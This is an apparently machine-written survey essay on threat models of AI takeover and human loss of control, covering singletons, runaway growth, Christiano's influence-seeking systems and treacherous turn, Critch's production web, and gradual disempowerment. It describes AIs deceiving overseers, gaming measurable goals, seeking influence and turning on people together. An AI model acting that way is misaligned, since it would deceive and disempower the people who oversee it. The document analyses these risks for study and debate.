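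Hanson's objection is still strong against the idea that superorganisms would merge until only one was left. A firm of a million loyal copies may outcompete a million separate workers without outcompeting ten similar firms. But if one group can win a war against the others, Shulman's argument does not require size to remain an advantage indefinitely.

### How growth can widen a lead

One power could also pull ahead through faster growth, without fighting anyone or changing anyone's loyalties. Suppose a leader's output is 2 and a follower's is 1. If both grow at the same exponential rate g, then

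x′ = g × x

where x is output and x′ is the speed at which it increases. Both outputs double in the same time, so the ratio stays at 2:1 however long the growth lasts.

The result changes if larger economies grow at higher percentage rates. AI might cause this if output pays for more AI workers, who produce more output, which pays for still more workers. A simple equation for it is

x′ = x²

which has the solution

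x(t) = x₀ ÷ (1 − x₀ × t)

where x₀ is output at the start.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 98% |

By time 0.4, the follower's output has grown by two thirds, while the leader's has grown to five times its original size. At time 0.5, the formula makes the leader's output infinite. No real economy can reach that point, so the equation can describe only the period before shortages of energy, materials or new ideas slow growth.

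### Could one country outgrow the world?

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) uses the same kind of equation to examine whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

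Trade is the first difficulty. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world trades freely, it behaves like one economy three times as large, and under the equation it grows faster than the American economy. If American output starts at 1 and the rest of the world's at 3, they reach about 1.4 and 30 at time 0.3, so the American share falls from 25% to less than 5%.

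A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else on its own. Davidson thinks this is plausible for the country that leads in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a comparable increase would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight turns 1:3 into 8:3, which is a 73% share. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

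But no country makes everything it needs. Semiconductors depend on specialised work in many countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to reproduce all of it. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output by two-thirds. The leader would still have more than half of what remained, and if economies doubled every few weeks, it could soon recover. It might instead separate gradually, or threaten to separate to get trade terms that preserved its lead.

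He finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy discoveries without repeating the research, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. Advanced AI would also need factories, raw materials and human workers, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI might teach a German company to build better robots with the machines it already has, but people in Germany could then take the robots apart and study them. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

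A commenter on the version of the essay posted to the forum LessWrong, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought Davidson overestimated this obstacle. The commenter argued that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so ideas would not leak 100 times faster just because one country was progressing 100 times faster. The comment refers to Kokotajlo's earlier argument that a slower takeoff could still produce a winner.

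Suppose the follower in the equation copies everything the leader does with a delay of 0.05. The leader's output is then 1.5 times the follower's at time 0.4, 2 times at time 0.45, and 6 times at time 0.49. Copying with a fixed delay slows the divergence but does not stop it while growth keeps accelerating. If foreign factories receive the new machines as soon as the leader designs them, the delay may be too short to matter.

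Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to keep its technology from spreading. He considers it most likely that the United States and its allies would do this to authoritarian countries, by extending existing restrictions on AI chip exports. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it, using obedient AIs to run the government and the economy.

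Members of a dominant bloc might hesitate to outgrow everyone else, because part of the bloc could later do the same to the rest of it. If 51 of 100 equal participants outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology might prevent such a split, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Even a single company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson thinks this unlikely. Suppose a company had a temporary monopoly on the best AI and owned $1 trillion of factories and machines, compared with $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Nine doublings would increase its capital to $512 trillion. To reach that in nine months, it would have to double its capital every month, whereas Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later judged faster doubling more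 plausible if AI software had already improved rapidly by then.

Peaceful growth of this kind need not harm anyone at first. People in the countries left behind could keep their property and be richer than they are now, but they would depend on the leader's restraint. The warning about permanent rule would apply again immediately, and the leader could choose to dispossess them. That leader might be a human government with obedient AIs rather than a misaligned AI.

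### Agreeing on an authority

Evenly matched powers may prefer to negotiate. According to Bostrom, a worldwide agreement could end arms races, slow the development of dangerous AI designs, protect digital minds from abuse and make the settlement of space orderly. Without one, colonists might use nearly all the resources they find to travel faster than their rivals.

Suppose two equal powers can fight for all the world's resources or sign a treaty to divide them equally. A power that always wants more would expect to get half either way if war destroyed nothing, but only 40% from fighting if war destroyed a fifth of the resources. A power that would be fully satisfied with 1% has even more reason to sign, because the treaty guarantees it everything it wants, while war gives it only an even chance of getting it.

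Governments often forgo such gains because they cannot check whether others are cheating. Reliable lie detectors would help, but Bostrom described how a leader could evade them by ordering subordinates to build a forbidden weapon in secret and then having the memory of giving the order erased. The leader would pass any later test honestly. Regular testing could prevent this only if it began before anyone could make such arrangements.

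Shulman thought superorganisms could solve much of the problem with joint inspection teams. If two of them signed a treaty, each would contribute copies of its members to every team. Each team would run inside a program whose code both sides could read and which protected the inspectors from tampering. Any inspector could raise the alarm alone. All messages would be public and too short to contain a hidden message, and the program would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved state. A country could therefore open its military sites to inspection without fear that the inspectors would leak its secrets. More superorganisms could join the scheme until it covered the world.

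Even if a violation is detected, the violator might win before anyone responds. Bostrom therefore considered an independent agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any signatory. Such an agency would itself be a singleton. He thought its creators would have a better chance of making it trustworthy than people have today, because they might already be superintelligent.

The parties would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. If a deal is worth a dollar and each of two parties insists on 60 cents, they won't reach one. An AI might be able to bind itself to reject anything less than 99 cents and prove this to the other party. The other would then have to accept a cent or get nothing, unless it had already bound itself to refuse unfair offers. If both had bound themselves to demand 99 cents, they could end up at war. Bostrom hoped that a shared sense of fairness would help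 them settle, and saw no clear reason why bargaining would long delay an agreement if they were ever going to reach one.

Shulman concluded that superorganisms make a singleton easier to form than one might otherwise expect. This increases the danger of a singleton with bad values and reduces the danger of unrestrained competition. The same trade-off applies to treaties in general. A common authority could stop a careless race, limit copying so that digital workers earned more than subsistence, and protect less productive ways of life from selection. But a mistake in its design might last forever. The authority could also dispossess humans if the AIs negotiated it among themselves and none represented human interests.

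Humans might try to secure their place in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought publication, mentions agreements to share power after AGI among the possible responses to the coming changes. It also warns that there may be no time for long deliberation, because AI would make events move much faster than human institutions.

### Many minds under one owner

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work in a Google research team, reject the idea of a single dominant intelligence. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they call the vision of one gigantic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption" and argue that intelligence has always been social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, and language and writing later let people build on knowledge that none of them could have worked out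 alone. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding the economy they served.

Evans and colleagues cite their own research on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 produced something like a debate between different points of view without being trained to, and encouraging the debate made their answers more accurate. Evans and colleagues expect future intelligence to grow like a city, with billions of humans and AIs working together in changing combinations.

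This is a good argument against picturing superintelligence as one uniform mind, but it is weaker evidence against a singleton. The debate takes place within one model, and whoever controls the model controls every side of it. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for internal disagreement, just as a state can contain millions of people who disagree. The history of groups growing larger could even support his forecast that a singleton will form.

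Their proposals for government are more relevant to who would be in control. They want public bodies to have AIs with different values that check private AIs and one another. For example, a labour department's AI might look for discrimination in a company's hiring software, while an AI in the courts examined the executive's risk assessments. Such institutions could prevent anyone from gaining supremacy, as long as no participant becomes strong enough to ignore them.

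The case for expecting a single mind begins with how easily many AIs could merge, since software, unlike a brain, can copy and exchange its parts.

Competition does not necessarily lead to one type of mind. Suppose generalist AIs earn 10 − 8p each, where p is their share of the population, and specialists always earn 4. When three quarters are generalists, both types earn 4 and neither displaces the other. Fiercer competition only returns the population to this balance faster. Many species survive alongside each other for a similar reason, since a successful predator reduces its own food supply and its prey evolve better defences.

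However, the balance preserves only the variety of jobs, and one owner could control them all. A sufficiently intelligent system might create its own specialists whenever they were useful. They could be as varied as the cells of a human body and, like those cells, would be unable to set their own goals or survive alone. Independent minds would remain competitive only if they could do something that a larger mind could not reproduce internally.

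It is uncertain whether advanced AIs would merge, even if merging were technically easy. The gains from extra intelligence might not justify the resources needed to achieve it. Independent researchers might try ideas that a single authority would never think of funding. Power also depends on position, so a brilliant citizen could make all the same decisions as a president and still not be obeyed. A coalition formed early enough might keep any one system from getting too far ahead.

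### What current gaps between developers can tell us

So far, no developer has pulled permanently ahead. By Epoch AI's 2026 count, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed by about four months. This is evidence that ideas spread quickly and that money alone has not secured a lasting lead.

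However, the importance of a lag depends on the speed of progress. With a four-month lag, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. If progress speeds up, the follower could therefore become unable to resist while staying only four months behind.

Frequent changes of leader among AI developers are also weak evidence about what would happen after AIs took over most research. The developer ahead at that point might improve its system faster than rivals could copy it. Bostrom's second transition could come even later and give one power supremacy after a long period of near equality.

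A developer's power also depends on resources other than its model. Two developers with equally capable software could have very different numbers of chips, and one might have the support of an army. Anyone can download an open model, but few people can afford to run a million copies of it. The counts therefore give some reason to expect several strong AI developers at first, but much less reason to expect that none of them will ever dominate.

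### Why a late singleton could be permanent

Bad governments rarely last forever, partly because they have neighbours. Bostrom pointed out that a stagnating state may lose people to more successful ones, copy their technology or suffer an invasion. Its citizens can see that life is better elsewhere and demand reform. A singleton, a single authority over the whole world, would have no neighbours, so none of these pressures would correct its mistakes.

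Digital minds could remove some of the internal pressures as well. Shulman imagined a government that used billions of copies of one loyal emulation as soldiers, police and officials. It would replace each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state after a short period of work, so their views could not drift. There might be one such copy for each of the other residents. Such a government could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on terrible weapons, but it could also make a totalitarian regime permanent.

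Control of space could also make an economic lead permanent. Otherwise, countries that had fallen behind might catch up once the leader ran out of new technology to discover. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. Davidson argues that if a country with 90% of world output claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would keep its advantage even after everyone had the same technology. He leaves open whether the leader could claim a larger share of those resources than its share of world output.

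Distance might eventually limit such control, but it would not do so within the solar system. A signal reaches the outer planets in hours, and empires in the age of sail governed colonies that were months away. Colonies around distant stars would be harder to supervise, although a singleton might send out only minds that it expected to remain loyal.

Lock-in does not have to fix every feature of society. A singleton could let people elect their representatives and change most laws, while preventing only war and attempts to overthrow it. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might deliberately preserve a variety of societies so that people could still learn from one another's successes and failures.

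The values of those who create the singleton would matter a great deal, and they could be worse if it forms late. Shulman warned that by the time emulations united, selection might already have given them quite inhuman values, which would then persist even though the competition had ended. He recommended carefully choosing and testing the first emulations for benevolence, so that any singleton they later formed would be closer to human values.

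## Later arguments for human loss of control that start from many AI systems

People might lose control of their future even if no single authority ever forms and many governments, companies and AIs go on competing. Later writers have given three arguments for how this could happen. Because no AI in these scenarios has a decisive strategic advantage that would let it seize control, each argument needs an explanation of how people lose control anyway, and of why they do not stop the process once they notice it.

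### Goals that are easy to measure

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe, both of which assume that engineers have not solved intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Christiano thought the catastrophe would probably not be a sudden takeover by one powerful, malicious system.

The slower failure begins with machine learning's reliance on results that can be measured quickly. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure that. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between how well people achieve goals they can measure quickly and how well they achieve goals they can't.

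Suppose a city has 100 police officers and 1,000 crimes a month, and victims report every crime. Each officer can either prevent two crimes a month or discourage five victims from reporting theirs. If all the officers work on prevention, there are 800 crimes and 800 reports. If they all discourage victims, there are 1,000 crimes but only 500 reports. An AI that learns to minimise reported crime will therefore recommend discouraging victims.

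People would notice early cases like this and choose better measures. Christiano further assumes that correcting the measures eventually becomes too complicated for human reasoning. People then hand that work to other AIs, which also pursue something easy to measure. Companies come to profit by manipulating customers, and when investors try to change the world with their money, their advisers deceive them about the results. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really do get richer for a while, even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong.

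The cheating that Ozer and colleagues observed among AI agents is some evidence for the premise about measurement. But people designed that experiment to catch cheating and could easily recognise it, so the experiment does not test Christiano's further premise that people will lose the ability to correct the measures.

This failure ends with humans losing influence and their values becoming one weak force among many. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, pointed out that Christiano did not describe AI directly causing extinction in this story. It is therefore an existential catastrophe only if the bad situation becomes permanent, and Christiano did not make clear how likely that is. In a comment on Clarke's post, Donald Hobson expected a worse ending if AIs optimised their measures hard enough. A law enforcement AI might start by improving education and reducing lead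 pollution, but he saw no sharp line between those policies and rewiring people's brains.

### Systems that seek influence

The other failure Christiano describes is closer to the classic texts and combines Bostrom's treacherous turn with instrumental convergence. Training tries out a huge number of ways to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wants to expand its own influence has reason to score well, because developers give more responsibility to systems that do. Favouring systems that seem honest would not remove such a system, because seeming honest would then be its best strategy.

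Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would do so by default. One reason for hope was that training changes a system in small steps, so it might produce one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to gain by pretending.

Christiano adds to the classic argument a way for many systems to turn on people without a leader or a plot, which he called a correlated automation failure. Society comes to depend on automated systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes a few of them misbehave. This creates conditions that developers did not train the others for, so more of them fail. Influence-seeking systems now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards than from continuing to cooperate.

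For example, suppose society runs on 100 automated systems and can recover from a crisis unless at least 30 of them fail. If each has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least 30 fail is less than one in a trillion. If all 100 share a flaw that has a 5% chance of making them all fail in a crisis, that chance is 5%. The average number of failures is five in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at the average would miss the higher risk in the second.

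The five AIs in the earlier example had to trust one another and divide a prize. Here each system only has to respond to the same event, so rewarding informers would achieve little. Drexler's remedy, variety among systems, would still help.

Christiano feared that smaller accidents might not warn people in time, because if people became good at stopping small failures, there might be no medium-sized ones before the last. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is some evidence against this, since hundreds of agents misbehaved together while people could still investigate and respond. People might still not act on such a warning, because making society less dependent on automated systems might be very expensive.

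This failure requires misaligned AIs and ends in a total loss of control, probably with a lot of destruction. Christiano also imagined a quieter version in which military leaders give an order that their automated forces ignore. He thought a fast takeoff would make events look more like the classic story, with the same problems arising inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

### A production web that nobody directs

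Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI causing it. In the main one, technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a network that Critch calls the production web. They can build almost anything with robots, and within a few years they need no human workers and no supplies from companies outside the network.

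Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, because the companies have switched to digital currencies that leave no familiar records. Courts see no harm, since they judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers benefit, and goods are cheap and plentiful. Even the companies' boards are unsure whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

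Critch then changed the details of the story but kept the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the most business, so the others relax theirs. People ask for a shutdown, which governments could achieve only through civil war.

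Critch calls a process like this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it does not much matter who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's plan than to persuade that friend alone. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, explained that it shifts attention from what particular firms may do to the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions.

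The idea closely resembles Bostrom's argument that competition can select away what people value. Critch's addition is mainly practical. If competition drives the process, correcting or closing one company will not stop it, because another will take its place. He therefore wanted less competitive pressure and AIs that strongly prefer not to displace people.

In a faster version of the story, three automated organisations remain rivals to the end. They build factories that each produce five more factories a day, so one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none shut down. The organisations avoid war by dividing the Earth and the space above it into three sectors, and nobody represents humans in the agreement.

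### Where the companies' goals go wrong

A fully automated company could still work for its shareholders. It could trade with other automated companies, produce as efficiently as any of them, and spend the profits as its shareholders wished. Shareholders need oxygen to live, so Critch's story needs a reason for the companies to act against their shareholders' most basic interests.

Part of the reason is misalignment. In the story, the companies' real objectives are opaque networks of parameters that training shaped to reward productive business practices. The owners never gave the companies the goal of keeping people alive, or at least never checked that the companies had it.

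Harm to third parties could also contribute to human loss of control, even if every AI is loyal to its owners. Suppose each of 100 companies can earn an extra $10 million by using a process that does $20 million of damage to the atmosphere, and the damage falls equally on the owners of all 100. The damage from one company's use costs its own owners only $0.2 million, so a loyal AI recommends the process. If all 100 companies use it, each group of owners gains $10 million and loses $20 million.

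All the owners would gain from a rule against the process, and their AIs could explain this to them. This version of the story therefore requires people to keep failing to agree on such a rule even as the air becomes almost unbreathable. People have often failed to agree about pollution, but the threat of extinction would give even the most selfish owner a much stronger reason to agree.

Critch also describes a "flash war", which could happen without misaligned goals or a long decline. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks, and each promises to answer an attack with total destruction. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened. The promised retaliation follows, either automatically or because human officers carry it out as instructed. Better detectors would reduce the danger, but Critch regards deterring threats with threats as an essential part of the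 cause.

### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people as well as they have for two reasons. People exercise deliberate control over them through votes and purchases. These institutions also need people to work, think, fight and pay taxes, which gives them a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. They argue that AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing human participation.

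People would lose their wages, as in Hanson's model, and also their part in decisions about what to produce and where to invest. A state that could collect taxes from AI companies and use AI for its police, army and offices would depend much less on its citizens. If human labour produced 60% of national output, a strike by half of all workers would stop about 30% of output, but if human labour produced only 2%, the same strike would stop 1%, and the government could ignore it.

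Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and have less need to bargain with taxpayers. The comparison supports only a tendency, since Norway has a great deal of oil and still serves its citizens well, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. If so, the strength of a country's institutions before AI takes over the work matters a lot.

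Culture also depends on people, though less obviously. So far, people have created and passed on every idea, and a culture that ruined its members' ability to work and raise children tended to disappear with them. AI systems could produce and spread ideas themselves, so a culture could survive even if it harmed people in this way. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* calls this one of the argument's best points, though it criticizes much of the rest.

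According to Kulveit and colleagues, losses in one area make losses in the others harder to repair. People without wages might vote for a tax on AI profits, but the taxed companies could spend part of those profits on lobbying and on media that turn voters against it. These institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, such as making products addictive, and AIs may be better at it than human employees.

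Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that they build on work by Bostrom, Hanson, Christiano and Critch. Their new claim is that much of what looks like human control today is a by-product of institutions needing people. A peer-reviewed version appeared later in 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of wealth and power shrinks but they may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs. They fear that people will eventually lose their influence permanently. This outcome could include extinction if people could no longer obtain food or protect themselves, but the argument does not require extinction.

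Matthew Barnett, who had predicted that AGI could push wages below subsistence, replied that a peaceful loss of relative power might be good from an impartial point of view. Aristocrats lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret it. This is a reasonable challenge to the view that losing relative power is a catastrophe in itself. But the people who gained power from the aristocrats were human, so the comparison works only if AIs, or whoever else gains power, would use it about as well. Few aristocrats starved, so the comparison also does not answer the worry about absolute disempowerment.

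### Whether aligned AIs would prevent it

Kulveit and colleagues think people could be disempowered even if no AI plots against them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes further and treats disempowerment as the baseline outcome even if every AI does what its user and developer want. In his view, people would voluntarily give AIs more and more power and probably not survive for long afterwards. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* holds that the most convincing versions of the argument depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining most of the power.

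The critics argue that self-interest would keep humans in control. If AIs give honest advice, a shareholder can ask whether a proposed change would leave shareholders powerless, and vote against it if so. Board members, ministers and voters can do the same. They need not cooperate or care about anyone else, because each only has to protect a position they already hold. Some of them would probably fail, and a small group of people might end up controlling nearly everything, which would be terrible for most people but would still leave humans in charge.

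On this view, complete disempowerment requires at least one further failure. AIs might lie or tamper with the information that people use to oversee them. Governments might give AIs the right to own property before anyone knows whether they can be trusted with it. Or a war might make states so desperate that they give up control to win. If none of these happens, human owners can still see what their AIs are doing and change it.

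Some of these safeguards may be weaker than they look. A company can do a lot of damage legally and without lying. An AI with no right to own property could still manage it for people who have stopped paying attention, and most small shareholders today have little idea what their companies do. Leaders also have less freedom than they seem to, because a chief executive who puts growth second may soon lose the job.

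Competition may put people who insist on staying in charge at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each have a loyal AI. One tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and the other gives the same instruction but adds that humans must remain in control. If this condition hinders the second AI at all, the first company becomes more powerful. This is a good reason to expect pressure to give up control, but the second company disappears only if it cannot survive in second place. The argument for complete disempowerment therefore depends on a version of the winner-takes-all premise, this time applied to every company and state. If the second company can stay in business, or a law imposes the same condition on both, its owners can keep control with only a modest sacrifice.

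### A personal AI against a corporate one

People might also have AIs that negotiate on their behalf. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends developing such representatives, but Kulveit, in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), argues that they would help only a little, because companies and governments could afford to run their own AIs on much more computing power. Someone who sues a large company today may outsmart its lawyers, who have human brains like everyone else's, but a person with a cheap AI would probably lose to a company with an expensive one.

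Kulveit adds that a company's AIs can share one goal and all their information, while the AIs of a million citizens represent a million different sets of wishes. Suppose a new rule would cost each of 10 million citizens $5 a year and earn one company $30 million. The citizens would lose $50 million in total, but no citizen would have reason to spend more than $5 fighting the rule, while the company could spend almost $30 million promoting it.

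Personal AIs could reduce this disadvantage. Each could offer $3.50 on the condition that nearly all the others did the same, which would raise about $35 million and outbid the company. Citizens rarely manage this because contacting one another and checking promises takes too long, but AIs might do both in seconds. One commenter on Kulveit's post argued that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies would not be the only ones with this advantage.

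Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. Another commenter had proposed such a system, in which a government gives every citizen an equally powerful AI and the AIs debate under fixed rules, as in a parliament. Both proposals depend on the state, one of the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to stop needing people. Citizens would therefore have to set up such a system while the government still needed them.

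How much a difference in intelligence matters in bargaining is partly an empirical question. Kulveit says his research group tried to study it by having AIs of different ability negotiate, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of money. He admits that without a theory of such bargaining, it is not clear that the weaker AI would lose.

### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, on sociological grounds. He credits them with taking politics, economics and culture seriously, but objects that people in them hardly resist. The scenarios contain only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to further losses, and leave out negative feedback such as protest, regulation or a change in public opinion. He considers this technological determinism,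 the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adapts. Historians have found that people decide whether to use the possibilities an invention opens.

Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe about a technology, even before it has its expected effects. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Widespread fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause political conflict long before AI was capable of taking control. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity". It might stop or reverse the handover of power, but it could also be very destructive. His criticism therefore suggests that the gradual scenarios are less likely, but not that the future is safe.

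The disagreement depends on whether people keep their ability to take decisions back as AIs gain control, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that every year AIs take over 20% of the important decisions that people still make, and people take back 5% of those that AIs make. The AIs' share then rises towards 80% and levels off, because at 80% the AIs would gain and lose the same number of decisions each year, 4% of the total. If people's ability to take decisions back instead shrinks in proportion to the share they still control, the AIs' share reaches about 97% after 20 years and continues towards 100%.

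Kulveit and colleagues can therefore accept that people will resist, provided that resistance weakens as people lose influence. Their point that institutions reinforce one another is a reason to expect this, but Jedlička's examples point the other way, since people may grow more alarmed as they lose more. One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up by Kulveit, similarly suggested that people are usually short-sighted but sometimes look ahead and act against their immediate incentives.

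Jedlička's complaint applies less to Christiano and Critch, who both expected resistance and gave reasons why it might fail. In Christiano's story, popular movements demand reform but do not know what to reform. In Critch's, governments would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on them. These obstacles are plausible, but they are parts of stories, and neither writer shows that resistance would usually fail.

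Later work has done more to organise these mechanisms than to measure them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart that leads from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford to survive. The chart helps locate points where a government could intervene, for example by guaranteeing people an income, but it includes no probabilities for the steps. Research on selection by Lo and Zhao and by Chassang uses formal models, but it concerns which AIs spread, not whether states and companies neglect people they no longer need.

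Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much control AI has over the economy, culture and government. This would show how quickly people were handing decisions to AI. To tell whether the process would stop by itself, researchers would also need to know how often people take decisions back, and whether doing so gets harder as AI does more of the work.
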